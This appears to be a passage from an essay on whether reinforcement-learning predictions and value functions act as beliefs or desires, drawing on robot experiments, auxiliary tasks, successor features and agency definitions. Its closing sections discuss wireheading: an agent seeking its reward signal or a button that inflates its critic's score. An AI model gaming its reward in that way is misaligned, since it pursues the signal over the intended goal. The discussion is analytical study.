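Sutton and colleagues tested the demons on the Critterbot, a three-wheeled robot with sensors for its surroundings and its own motors. Two of the experiments each used a single prediction demon. In one, they repeatedly drove the robot at a wall, and the demon accurately predicted how many time steps, of about 30 milliseconds each, remained before the front sensor registered an obstacle. In the other, the robot spun up to a standard speed and then stopped, and the demon predicted how long the stop would take. They ran this first on carpet, then held the robot in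 the air, and finally put it on a wooden floor, and after each change the prediction adjusted to the new stopping time. The robot followed a fixed routine in both experiments, so the predictions did not affect its behaviour.

In a further experiment, eight control demons learned at once, each with a different sensor reading as its pseudo-reward: four proximity sensors, the magnetometer, the speed of one wheel, a heat sensor, and the beacon of the charging station. For 100,000 time steps, or nearly three hours, the robot turned left, turned right or stopped more or less at random, and all eight demons learned from what happened. Every so often the experimenters switched learning off and let the robot follow one demon's policy for 250 steps, ten times from each of three starting angles. By the end all eight policies were close to optimal. Under the policy for a sensor on its tail, the robot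 quickly turned to the angle that gave the highest reading and stopped there, and under the wheel-speed policy it kept spinning. The robot needed about 25,000 steps to learn a single policy of this kind by following it, so learning all eight took four times as long.

In the last experiment, the robot wandered at random around a pen for about eight and a half hours. A control demon then learned, from two passes over the recording, how to get high near-term readings from the front light sensor. The experimenters put the robot in the middle of the pen, facing away from a bright light, and gave the demon control. The robot typically turned at once and drove to the light.

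Before the experimenters hand over control, the demon already has its estimates, but the robot doesn't seek light. Afterwards, the robot uses the same estimates to go straight to the lamp. Their content, accuracy and training history haven't changed, so whether they play the role of a desire depends on whether something else uses them to choose actions. This supports the premise that predicting a quantity is not the same as wanting it. It also undermines the premise that a state that has to be accurate is a belief, if that means only a belief, because these estimates were trained as forecasts and then used to steer the robot.

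Sutton and colleagues focus on how to learn such predictions and say they offer only suggestive comments on how an agent could use them.

### Thousands of predictions at once

Psychologists use "nexting" for the small predictions people constantly make about what they will sense next, such as the next note of a melody. In *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (2011), Modayil, White and Sutton had a robot, the Critterbot, make 2,160 such predictions in parallel. It predicted the readings of its 53 sensors and 487 randomly chosen components of its internal description of the situation, each over four timescales from about 0.1 to 8 seconds. Each prediction was a value function with one of these signals in place of reward, and an ordinary laptop updated all of them in 55 milliseconds, well within the robot's 100-millisecond cycle.

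While it learned, the robot followed the wall of a two-metre pen by a fixed rule, with a random action one time in twenty. It passed a lamp on each circuit of about 40 seconds, and its prediction for the light sensor came to rise and fall before the sensor's reading did. Averaged over 100 circuits, the learned prediction closely matched the discounted sum of the readings that followed. Most of the learning took half an hour. The predictions got worse for a while when the robot stopped near the lamp to let its motors cool, which it had not learned to expect. By the end of the run, which lasted more than three hours, the error on the eight-second light prediction was almost as low as the lowest an offline calculation could achieve with the same features.

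The robot passed the lamp hundreds of times, and its predictions of the light improved, but it never slowed down to stay in the light longer or sped up to reach it sooner. The predictions couldn't affect its movement because the wall-following rule didn't use them.

Modayil and colleagues cite evidence of similar learning in animals. In sensory preconditioning experiments, animals learn that one stimulus predicts another, although neither is good or bad for them. This learning doesn't show in their behaviour until the experimenter connects one of the stimuli to a response, for example by following it with a shock. An animal may therefore have many predictions that don't affect its behaviour yet but could later.

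White and colleagues extended the method to policies the robot wasn't following. In their main experiment, the robot moved at random while learning 795 predictions about what each sensor would do if it followed one of five simple policies, such as driving forward or rotating clockwise. To test the predictions, the robot interrupted its random movement every five seconds on average, followed one of the five policies for five seconds and compared the result with the prediction. The average error ended below 1.0, the score a learner would get by always guessing the average return. White and colleagues concluded that the predictions explained a substantial part of the variation, but a score just below 1.0 would be only a small improvement over guessing the average.

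They then gave the robot 1,000 randomly generated policies and had it learn one prediction about each, though the robot never adopted any of them. Testing every policy by following it would have taken too long, so they tracked the projected Bellman error instead, which fell over seven hours. This is only indirect evidence that the predictions are accurate. White and colleagues had found with 265 predictions that the projected error rises and falls with the error against real returns, but a low projected error doesn't guarantee a good prediction, as in the example where the bell and the lamp share a number.

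### Accurate for poor reasons

In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) argue that accuracy alone does not make such predictions knowledge. They start from the traditional philosophical view that knowledge is justified true belief, and they accept accuracy as a stand-in for truth but not for justification. A learner that predicts random values will occasionally be exactly right, so one correct prediction shows little. Accuracy could instead be measured over many situations, but someone has to choose which ones, and Kearney and Pilarski argue that nothing in the world favors one set over another.

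This point is adapted from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who in 1976 described a man looking at a real barn in a district where, unknown to him, most of the other barns are only painted fronts. The man is right that it is a barn, but how reliably he can identify barns by sight depends on whether one considers that barn, that district or the whole country.

Their practical example is a robotic arm that a person was using to handle objects. Two learners predicted the angle of the elbow motor over roughly the next two and a half seconds, using the same question functions but representing the situation differently. One learner's prediction rose and fell before the angle did, while the other's only followed the angle. The second learner had the lower error both moment by moment and over the whole trial, so anyone judging by error alone would have chosen the learner that wasn't anticipating the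 movement.

Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, show that judging a prediction by its error alone can be misleading. In the computer game *Minecraft*, a simulated agent in a walled pen learned to predict whether it would touch something if it reached out. One learner used 100 pixels from the agent's view. The other had a single feature that was always on, so its predictions could only reflect whether the agent had been touching something lately. The second learner scored better on a measure of error closely related to the one White and colleagues used. But when other learners used its output to predict whether the agent would touch something after turning left or right, their predictions failed badly. Kearney and colleagues recommend examining the learning process to check whether a prediction's features are relevant to its question.

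Comparing prediction errors can favor the worse learner, but it doesn't always. In the nexting experiment, a single always-on feature gave clearly worse errors on the eight-second light prediction.

Kearney and Oxton (2019) raise a more radical objection in *Making Meaning*. They deny Sutton and colleagues' claim that a single general value function has meaning on its own. Following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, they say that someone who concludes from smoke that there are campers in the forest must sense the smoke, connect it with fire, and then apply a general idea, such as a campfire rather than a lightning strike. They argue that a general value function makes the connection but doesn't apply a general idea. It averages over all the agent's experience, so it can't represent that the wall the robot has just hit is the same one it hit ten steps ago. They think a model built from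 many related predictions might supply what is missing.

If Kearney and Oxton are right, the robot's predictions are at best a primitive sort of belief, because they lack the concepts a person would use to believe the same thing. This is a problem for the argument that a critic is a belief, but it is equally a problem for the view that a critic is a desire, since a desire for reward would seem to need a concept of reward just as much. None of these objections shows that a prediction influences what the agent does. The belief role, as defined earlier, is less demanding than knowledge. A state fills it if the state is meant to match the world and something revises it when it doesn't. The prediction that only tracks an elbow meets both conditions, though barely.

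### Pixel control

The Critterbot's predictions did not influence its behaviour because the two used separate sets of weights. In modern agents, however, predictions often share a neural network with the policy. An auxiliary task is an extra problem that engineers give a network during training so that it develops better internal features. The best-known early agent trained with auxiliary tasks is UNREAL, which Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues built at DeepMind and described in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016).

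UNREAL adds three tasks to A3C, an actor–critic agent that plays video games from the screen image. In A3C, one network condenses the recent images into an internal summary, and two small output layers, called heads, compute the policy and the value estimate from this summary.

Pixel control divides the central part of the screen into 400 small cells. Each cell's pseudo-reward is how much its pixels change from one frame to the next. For every cell and action, a new head estimates how much the cell would change in total if the agent took that action and from then on did whatever changed that cell most. These are 400 control demons in Horde's terms.

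For reward prediction, the network is given three successive frames and classifies the next reward as positive, negative or zero. Because rewards are rare in many games, the engineers replay stored experience so that half of the examples contain a reward. They can skew the data this way because the agent uses the reward predictor only to shape its features.

Value replay trains the ordinary critic further on recent stored experience. The critic still learns partly from its own predictions, because its target is the sum of up to 20 observed rewards plus its estimate of later rewards.

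Jaderberg and colleagues tested the agent on 13 levels of a three-dimensional game called Labyrinth, where it explored mazes, collected fruit and played laser tag. A3C alone averaged 54% of an expert human's score, and UNREAL averaged 87%. That is about 1.6 times as much, not more than double as the paper says, although the median did double, from 45% to 92%. UNREAL also needed about a tenth as much experience, on average, to match A3C's best score. On 57 Atari games it averaged 880% of expert human performance, a record at the time, but the median was 250%, so a few games with very high scores pulled up the mean. All of these averages come from the three best training runs at each point, which raises every agent's reported score.

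Jaderberg and colleagues also compared different kinds of extra task. On three navigation levels, learning to control the pixels worked better than learning to predict their immediate changes, which worked better than learning to reconstruct the image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but left the agent with a worse final score than A3C alone. They suspect that the agent wasted effort on reconstructing irrelevant parts of the image. They motivate control with the example of a baby who learns to see as much red as possible. To predict how much red it could see, the baby has to understand that it can pull a red toy closer, crawl towards one, or cry until a parent brings one. This knowledge is useful for other goals, but the baby doesn't need it to reconstruct the colour in front of it.

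UNREAL never takes an action because a pixel-control head recommends it. Pixel control does have a reward signal, action values, and a policy that seeks the largest value, which is almost everything that might lead someone to call it a desire. Jaderberg and colleagues write that the agent "also maximises many other pseudo-reward functions", and their formal objective adds the expected pseudo-rewards to the real one. But the 400 policies exist only in the sense that the estimates imply what each would do, and Jaderberg and colleagues say that they make no direct use of them. If an engineer reversed the sign of every pixel-control estimate in a trained agent, its next action would be the same.

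The separation is less clean during training, because the heads share features with the policy. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that if the pixel-control task has too much weight, the features will favour whatever changes the pixels most, and the agent might indirectly seek out flickering, unpredictable scenes. This is a conjecture, but the mechanism is plausible. Even if it happened, the agent wouldn't be following the pixel-control policies. Learning them would have affected its behaviour through the shared features.

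### Why the extra tasks help

Engineers now use auxiliary tasks routinely. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as extra predictions made from the agent's internal representation, each with its own parameters, that improve the representation indirectly. They let the agent learn more from the same experience, which matters most when reward is scarce. The survey adds that they can improve exploration by guiding the agent towards states that are informative for the extra tasks, which is another way they could affect behaviour.

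In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a model in which an encoder turns each observation into an internal code, a second network predicts the next code from the current code and the action, and an auxiliary head predicts some chosen quantity from the code. They prove that if the world is deterministic and both predictions are perfect, two observations must get different codes whenever the chosen quantity differs between them or would differ after the same sequence of actions.

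In one experiment, a network is trained on images that contain between zero and eight objects. Actions add or remove an object, and the reward is 1 when the count equals a set number, say four, and 0 otherwise. Images with two and three objects both have a reward of 0, so a network that only had to predict reward could treat them alike. But adding one object to three gives the reward and adding one to two doesn't, so a network that also has to predict what happens next must tell them apart. The same reasoning separates all nine counts, and the network's codes for the images did form nine clusters. Training on reward prediction alone separated the counts only coarsely, and training on next-code prediction alone collapsed every image into a single cluster. When a fixed random function of the image replaced the reward, the codes kept information about where the objects were and were no longer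 grouped by count.

The theorem assumes perfect training, and it establishes which images the network must keep apart but not which it must merge. The clusters sometimes spread into large blobs, and the published plots show them at their tightest. Still, the experiment bears directly on whether predicting something implies pursuing it. The data came from a policy that acted at random, and Yu and colleagues point out that the training does not require anyone to maximise the predicted quantity. That quantity was reward, and the network learned what leads to it without acting to obtain it.

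Auxiliary tasks don't always help. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) had the critic predict its own next internal representation and found that this was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. It conjectures that the task keeps information in the critic when reward provides little, but interferes when reward is informative enough. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), auxiliary tasks help most when the agent needs information missing from its current observation, because predicting it forces the network to remember the past or infer what is hidden. The paper also notes that the auxiliary heads operate only in training and don't affect how the finished agent acts.

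### What the reward critic has that the others lack

These cases show that an agent can have a value function for a quantity without pursuing it, which refutes one simple argument for the desire reading. The Critterbot learned value functions for light, heat and motor current, but pursued none of them until a demon was given control of the robot. UNREAL learned how to maximise pixel change in each of 400 patches of the screen, but never acted to do so. Even a prediction of reward doesn't necessarily guide what an agent does. UNREAL makes two predictions of reward, one in its critic and one in its reward-prediction head, and only the critic's is used to teach the agent what to do.

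It doesn't follow that the critic is a belief, because some agents use its estimates to pick actions, and others use its errors to train the component that picks them. The critic may also hold ordinary information about the world. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examined the critic of an actor–critic agent in Crafter, a survival game, by altering one detail of a situation at a time and recording how the value estimate changed. Items in the agent's inventory, such as wood and swords, had a large effect, apparently because the critic used them to estimate how far the agent had progressed and so how much reward was left to collect. This looks like a belief about the game, but during training the agent also used the critic's estimates to adjust its policy towards more rewarding actions, which no pixel-control head does.

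Someone who thinks the critic is only a belief can answer that its connection to the actor is not part of the critic. A thermometer doesn't become a desire for warmth when an engineer wires it to a boiler, and on this view any desire belongs to the whole system. An opponent can reply that, on the functional account, a state's connections distinguish a desire from a belief, so a prediction with the right connections to action would be a desire whatever its origin.

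## What makes an agent pursue the quantity it predicts

One can test whether a connection to action can turn a forecast into a desire by keeping the estimate the same and changing only the connection. Suppose four robots at the fork have learned the same accurate estimates. The first doesn't use them. In the second, the engineer used them to train an actor and then removed them. The third ranks its options by them whenever it chooses, and the fourth has a fixed response that triggers when an estimate gets high enough. The use test, which raises the estimate for one option and checks whether the agent then chooses that option more, distinguishes these robots even though they learned identical forecasts.

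### Idle estimates and departed critics

Nothing uses the Critterbot's light prediction, so it fails the use test and there is no reason to call it a desire. It still plays the role of a belief, because the learning rule keeps correcting it against the sensor. A strict functionalist might object that a belief must also help produce action. The natural reply is that this one would if something used it, as the light-seeking demon's estimates did once the experimenters gave that demon control.

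For an actor–critic agent, the result of the test depends on when it is run. Suppose the coin-tossing robot is still learning, with 0.675 stored for the fork, and the engineer writes a false value of 2 for the lamp. A right turn then produces an error of 0.9 × 2 − 0.675 = 1.125, compared with 0.225 for a left turn, and the actor shifts towards turning right. So the estimate passes the test during training.

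After training, the engineer can delete the critic and run the actor alone, as often happens with language models. The actor might store a preference of 2 for left and 0 for right, which a standard formula turns into an 88% chance of going left. These preferences don't predict reward, so nothing that happens at the pad could show that 2 was too high. The critic helped form them during training but plays no part in the robot's choices once it is deleted. If this robot wants anything, it does so without estimating reward, because it no longer has a value function.

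### Ranking the options

An estimate influences behavior most directly when the agent consults it to choose an action. The robot with stored action values does this, and so did AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading professionals at the board game Go. AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, and a value network scored positions that the search reached. Moves that led to high-scoring positions became more likely. Butlin points out in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that this happens during play and requires neither a reward signal nor any learning.

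How much such an estimate matters depends on how far ahead the agent searches. Suppose the engineer again writes 2 for the lamp, in a robot that looks one step ahead. The robot compares 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on the right with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on the left, and turns right. A robot that looks two steps ahead reaches the pads in its search, computes 0.45 for the right and 0.9 for the left, and turns left without using the false number. The same estimate therefore passes the use test in the first robot and fails it in the second.

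In a planner, the value estimate stands in for the part of the future that the search hasn't covered. This resembles a belief, since a person also relies on a guess about a restaurant until she can read the menu. A robot with stored action values has no better information to use, so its estimates always determine its choice and look more like preferences.

### Responses that a prediction sets off

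Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound came before food, and then salivated at the sound alone. They did not have to choose anything, and salivating did not bring the food. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (2022) describes a simple computational version called Pavlovian control, citing a 2014 paper by Modayil and Sutton. The agent learns to predict a stimulus, and a fixed rule produces the response when the stimulus is present or when the prediction crosses a threshold. Learning changes the prediction but not the response.

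Suppose a robot brakes whenever its estimated chance of a collision in the next second passes 0.5. If the engineer raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.6, the robot brakes, so the estimate affects its behaviour. But raising the estimate makes a collision less likely. If the engineer connected the same estimate to the accelerator, the robot would speed up instead, making a collision more likely. Whether the robot's behaviour promotes or prevents a collision therefore depends on its response to the estimate, which the engineer chooses separately.

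An estimate can affect an agent's behaviour without the agent pursuing the quantity it estimates. The use test is whether a higher estimate for an option leads the agent to take that option. The braking robot doesn't pass, because it has one estimate and no options to compare. The pigeon whose pecks cancelled its food is a similar case, since its prediction of food set off the pecking that stopped the food.

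The pigeon's on-and-off pecking also points to a practical problem for a robot that brakes when it predicts a collision. If braking prevents the collision, a learner that predicts what actually happens will lower its estimate until the robot stops braking and hits the wall. The engineer can avoid this by using a general value function to predict what would happen if the robot did not brake. The collision prediction then stays high however well the brakes work.

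Sometimes a system responds to its prediction only by signaling someone else. In the pilot study *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (2021), people tracked an event that recurred on a roughly regular schedule, and a machine cued them when its prediction of the event passed a threshold. The prediction could influence what the participants did without the machine needing to value the result, and any goal was the participants' own.

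The threshold rule does not fully describe real animals. According to *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), Pavlovian responses are automatic and rely on mappings that evolution specified, but they also reflect a hard-wired motivational system that is immediately sensitive to hunger and thirst. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) adds that these responses adapt rapidly when the outcome's worth changes. A response triggered by a threshold on a forecast would not adapt this way, because the forecast that food is coming is just as accurate for a dog that has eaten as for a hungry one. The response must also depend on a separate signal of what the food is worth now.

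### Adding 10 to everything

Adding 10 to both of the robot's action values makes them absurd as forecasts but doesn't change which turn it chooses. The original values, 0.9 and 0.45, have an average of 0.675 and a difference of 0.45. Adding 10 to each raises the average to 10.675 and leaves the difference the same. The accuracy of the forecasts depends on both the average and the difference, while the choice between the two turns depends only on the difference.

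| What the estimate does | Raise the estimate for one option | Add 10 to every estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing reads it | No change in behaviour | No change in behaviour |
| It trains an actor | The actor shifts towards that option | The actor's average update stays the same |
| It ranks stored actions | The agent picks that option, if the rise is large enough | No change in behaviour |
| It sets off a response at a threshold | The response starts if the estimate passes the threshold | The response never stops |

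With 10 added everywhere, a left turn produces an error of 0.9 × 11 − 10.675 = −0.775, and a right turn produces 0.9 × 10.5 − 10.675 = −1.225. Both errors are 1 lower than before, so the gap between them is still 0.45. Shifting the error by the same amount for every action does not change the actor's average update, for the same reason that the fork's own estimate does not.

Adding a constant to the utility of every outcome leaves the preferences unchanged. The same is not true of probabilities, since adding 0.2 to both the chance of rain and the chance of a dry day makes them total more than 1. A robot uses its stored values as a utility scale when it ranks them. But if it brakes when an estimate crosses a threshold, the level of the estimate matters, as it does for a belief about whether something will happen.

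Accuracy and good choices can also come apart in the other direction. Suppose the right pad pays 0.98, so that the true values are 0.9 for left and 0.882 for right. A critic with estimates of 0.89 and 0.892 is within 0.01 on each, which is an excellent forecast, and it sends the robot the wrong way. (The mistake costs only 0.018.)

The claim that only differences between estimates affect an agent's choices holds exactly for stored action values, but not for every agent that looks ahead. If a third pad beside the fork gives an immediate reward of 0.95, a robot that looks one step ahead chooses it over going left, which scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If 10 is then added to the estimates for the bell and the lamp, going left scores 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, and the robot goes left even though the nearby pad is still better, because the constant raised the estimates but not the immediate reward. The level of the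 estimates matters whenever an agent compares an estimate with an actual reward.

### Storing predictions apart from preferences

A single action value doesn't show what it is made of. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, take it apart. They describe each step by a list of features, written φ, and treat the reward as a weighted sum of them:

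r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

The weights w give the worth of each feature. The successor features, written ψ, are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect under a given policy. Each one is a general value function whose pseudo-reward is that feature. The action value follows from the two lists:

Q(s, a) = ψ₁(s, a)w₁ + ψ₂(s, a)w₂ + …

Suppose the robot tracks charge and noise. The bell makes a noise of 1 when the robot arrives, on the first step after the fork, so no discount applies. The charge comes one step later, at the pad. The successor features for (charge, noise) are therefore (0.9, 1) for a left turn and (0.45, 0) for a right turn.

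With weights of (1, 0), only charge counts, and the robot goes left because left is worth 0.9 and right is worth 0.45. With the same predictions but weights of (1, −1), noise counts against a route as much as charge counts for it. Left is now worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and right is still worth 0.45, so the robot goes right, even though it still predicts more charge on the left.

Here the two roles belong to different numbers. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the weights can reflect "the taste of the agent", as when water matters more to a thirsty animal, and *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) also describes each weight as a "preference" towards a feature. This separation provides what the threshold rule lacked, because hunger could change the weight on food without changing any prediction of food.

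The idea goes back to *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993), which showed that temporal-difference methods can learn to represent a state by the states likely to follow it. In that version, each place has its own entry. The prediction for a left turn would include 1 for the bell and 0.9 for the left pad, and the weights would be the rewards for arriving at each place. Suppose we run the devaluation test on this robot by setting the left pad's reward to 0 and putting the robot on it once. The weight for the pad drops to 0, and at the fork the value of a left turn is immediately 0.9 × 0 = 0. The robot turns right, although it has no model to search and has not travelled the route again. Passing the devaluation test therefore doesn't prove that an agent plans. One way to check whether it does is to block the path from the bell to the pad and let the robot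 find the block by starting at the bell. A planner would work out at the fork that going left no longer leads to the pad. The robot with Dayan's representation would still have the old 0.9 stored for that turn.

Belief and desire are harder to separate than the example suggests, partly because an agent can learn its weights. Barreto and colleagues note that it can do this by fitting the rewards it observes, which is an ordinary prediction problem. These weights are estimates of how much reward each feature brings, and an unexpected reward corrects them. The weight on charge would then be a belief about reward in the same sense that the critic was. If an engineer or a hunger signal sets the weight directly, no observation can show that it is wrong. The same number can therefore be a learned estimate of reward or a basic preference, depending on what can change it.

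The other complication is that successor features describe a policy, and old preferences may have picked that policy. Suppose the robot starts in the corridor, one step before the fork, where it can also take a side door to a quiet pad that gives a reward of 0.2. It has stored predictions only for always turning left, which give (0.81, 0.9) for walking on. With weights of (1, −1), walking on seems to be worth −0.09, so the robot takes the side door. But if it walked on and turned right, it would get 0.405. The stored predictions are accurate, but they describe a policy chosen when the robot didn't mind noise.

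Barreto and colleagues' remedy is to store predictions for several policies and, at each step, take the action that scores highest under any of them. If the robot also stored the predictions for always turning right, (0.405, 0), it would walk on. They prove that the method does at least as well as every stored policy when the estimates are exact. If the estimates are off by up to ε, it can do worse than the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 for errors of 0.01 and a discount of 0.9.

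### A humanoid that takes its preferences as input

Engineers have built this separation into much larger systems. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) defines a behavioural foundation model as an agent that trains without any particular task and can then approximate the best policy for many reward functions, which a user specifies after training. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) counts successor features as an early example. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes the simplest design, in which the user supplies w and the agent multiplies it by its stored predictions to select actions.

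*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to control a real Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints. It builds on a model for simulated humanoids from *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025). Li and colleagues trained their model in simulation without a task reward, and used 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long, to keep the robot's behaviour human-like. The model learns its own features. To set a task, the user writes a reward function, such as one for keeping the pelvis at a certain height. The software scores a sample of training states with this function, multiplies each state's learned features by its score, and averages the results to get a list of numbers called z, which has the same role as w.

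Without retraining, the same robot sat down, crouched, walked at a set velocity or raised its arms, depending on the list it was given. Adding the reward for raised arms to the reward for walking backwards made it do both.

This is strong evidence that engineers can change what a working robot pursues without changing what it has learned. But unlike the weights at the fork, z affects the predictions, because they forecast what the robot's policy will do and that policy depends on z. When the user changes the list, the robot adopts another policy with its own forecasts, whereas the toy robot re-scores a fixed set of forecasts.

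The physical robot doesn't use the critics' predictions. Li and colleagues use the critics to train the policy in simulation, where the critics receive 463 measurements, including the robot's exact height and the velocities of its body parts. The policy receives only a recent history of its actions and sensor readings. The finished robot still takes preferences as an input, so a user can change its aims.

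Some of the robot's aims are not in z, the list of numbers that specifies its task. Two other critics also trained the policy, one rewarding human-like movement and the other penalising unsafe states such as joints at their limits. When someone shoved the robot while it held a T-shaped pose, it pulled in its arms, took several quick steps, and only then reopened its arms, although z specified only the pose. The list is also an imperfect record of what the user asked for, because it depends on which stored states the software happens to sample. Different samples for the same arm-raising reward produced different movements, and on one simulated task a few samples led to very poor performance.

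### The mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions came to have different effects. Applying this definition does not require finding a number that an engineer has labelled as a preference. The paper's simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. It finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left.

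The experimenters then move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse switches sides, its choice depends on the choice's consequences. A rock that happens to block a pipe also has an effect, but it is not an agent, because its shape would not change if the pipe were wider.

The same method separates what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Changing how slippery the ice is can change the mouse's choice. But if the experimenters make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the ice no longer affects its choice, so the mouse was using its position only to get cheese. The worth of the cheese still matters after they remove everything downstream of it, provided that the mouse's choice can affect the cheese.

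This definition has an awkward result for trained machines. Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a reinforcement learner as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. In general they do not count the finished policy, which is frozen and so will not adapt. Similarly, a thermostat doesn't adapt if someone swaps its heater for a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently for a cooler. On this account the frozen robot at the fork is not an agent, though the robot together with its training is. However, a frozen policy could still contain a planner that responds to new information within a single run, and Kenton and colleagues' "in general" allows for that.

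They then apply the definition to an actor and a critic in a task with one decision. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts the reward for each possible action. They model the actor's goal as the critic's prediction for the action taken, and the critic's goal as minus the squared difference between that prediction and the reward received. If the critic predicts 0.9 and the reward is 1, the critic scores −0.01. It would score the same if the reward were 0.8, so a higher reward does not in itself improve its score.

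Their method classifies the actor and the critic as separate agents because they respond to different changes. Changing how actions lead to rewards while holding the actor fixed makes the critic revise its estimates. Making the same change while holding the critic fixed does not affect the actor, because its goal depends only on the critic's estimates. In these terms, the critic pursues accuracy and the actor pursues high estimates from the critic, so neither pursues reward.

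Kenton and colleagues also draw the system without the critic's number. This leaves a single agent that chooses an action to obtain reward, a description they consider less detailed but equally accurate. They insist on a correct diagram because of an easy mistake that Paul Christiano had pointed out. A modeller who treats the critic as the only agent, and the actor as part of its surroundings, would conclude that the system is not trying to influence reward, which is false in any practical sense. More generally, they say that whether something counts as a goal depends on which variables the model includes.

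The actor–critic result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Kenton and colleagues wrote the two goals into the example rather than discovering them by experimenting on a trained agent. They then showed that their procedure recovers those goals, assuming that both parts optimise perfectly. Their critic also learns only from rewards, whereas a temporal-difference critic learns partly from its own later estimates. Still, the example gives a precise version of the idea that one part of a system can predict a quantity while another part pursues it.

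### When there is no separate wire

The same estimate can do nothing, steer a robot to a pad or set off its brakes, so the estimate alone can't be the desire. The connection alone isn't the desire either, because a connection with no estimate favours nothing, and the connection to the brakes causes behaviour without making the robot pursue what it predicts. A better account is that an estimate plays the role of a desire when the agent uses it to select whatever scores higher. On this account, the critic's link to the actor matters because it can make a forecast also function as a desire.

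A critic of this view can point out that every example so far has parts an engineer can separate, while a neural network trained end to end, from camera image to motor command, may not. In an agent like A3C, for example, one shared network feeds both a policy head and a value head. If the engineer raises the value head's output after training, the next action stays the same, so the estimate fails the use test. But the shared layers may already carry most of the information about how well things are going, and the policy head may use it. Changing those layers may change both the forecast and the action. Deleting the value head may therefore leave the forecast in place, and whether the estimate affects the agent's actions depends on where in the network one locates it.

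*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, a blog post on how brains and machines change their goals, points out that learned policies and value functions compress a lot of information about rewards and the world into one small object. When the reward changes, they should change in a complicated way, so one would not expect to be able to remove the old goal and insert a new one. Successor features avoid this problem only because they were designed to.

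The post also suggests that deep networks may be close to linear inside, in which case goals might be separable and adjustable even when no one planned it. It describes this hopeful picture as very speculative. A commenter gives a good reason to be cautious about blending, which is that a driver with one policy for turning left at a junction and another for turning right doesn't want the average of the two.

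The objection refutes the idea that every agent has an identifiable connection between its predictions and its actions. It is less damaging to the functional claim, which is about what would happen if the forecast were different and everything else stayed the same. Kenton and colleagues say that a variable's causal relationships are ill-defined unless it is clear how to measure and change the variable. The robot's 0.45 is easy to measure and change. In an end-to-end network, researchers first have to find a pattern of activity that tracks future reward, then change it and see whether the agent's choices follow. They also have to show that they changed the forecast without changing anything else the policy reads, such as the network's representation of the lamp. If no change to the network could alter the forecast alone, there would be no definite answer to whether the forecast or the representation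 of the lamp was causing the agent's choices.

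## Whether an agent that follows its critic wants reward

An agent that uses its critic to choose the higher-scoring option has a state that works like a desire, but it isn't yet clear what the desire is for. Suppose the engineer at the fork wires the pads to a meter, which measures the charge flowing into the robot and sends its reading to the training process as the reward. The left pad delivers a charge of 1 and the right pad 0.5, so the readings are also 1 and 0.5. The critic learns the same values as before, and the robot goes left.

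The robot may want the reward signal, which is now the meter's reading. It may want a feature of the world that has always come just before reward, such as the charge, the pad or even the bell. Or it may want a high output from its own critic, however that output is produced. Turning left gets it more of all of these, so its left turns can't show which one it wants, however many we observe.

An agent can choose by its critic's output without wanting that output to be high, as the robots at the fork do. Similarly, someone who goes to the restaurant she thinks is best wants a good meal, and a pill that made her think well of every restaurant would be no substitute. Suppose a button next to the bell writes a score of 100 into the critic and does nothing else. A robot that imagines pressing the button and scores the result with its current critic gives it 0, because the result includes no charge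 and no meter reading. The robot would press the button only if it predicted what its critic would output afterwards and chose the action with the highest predicted output.

### A demon that edits desires

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steve Byrnes (2021) argues that a value function can amount to a set of desires, mostly for things other than reward. He considers a model-based agent that must also learn to predict the reward on each step and the total future reward. The agent can't query the real reward function about hypothetical situations, so it learns about that function only from the rewards it receives.

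Byrnes redescribes this agent as two characters. One, whom he calls DEDRA, makes decisions based on her desires and starts out with none. The other is "a little demon" who can get inside her head and edit them. The desires represent the learned value function together with the learned prediction of each step's reward, and the demon represents the learning rule. The demon sees the reward signal and how far DEDRA thinks her desires are fulfilled, and tries to make the two match. If she gives some outcome 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the points.

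The demon doesn't understand the world or what DEDRA's desires mean, so it works by rules of thumb. For example, it might change the desirability of whatever she is thinking about when the discrepancy appears. Byrnes says that DEDRA and the demon together maximise reward, while DEDRA on her own pursues whatever she wants after the demon's edits. She can come to want reward itself, but only if her model of the world contains a concept of reward and the demon has assigned some of the credit to that concept.

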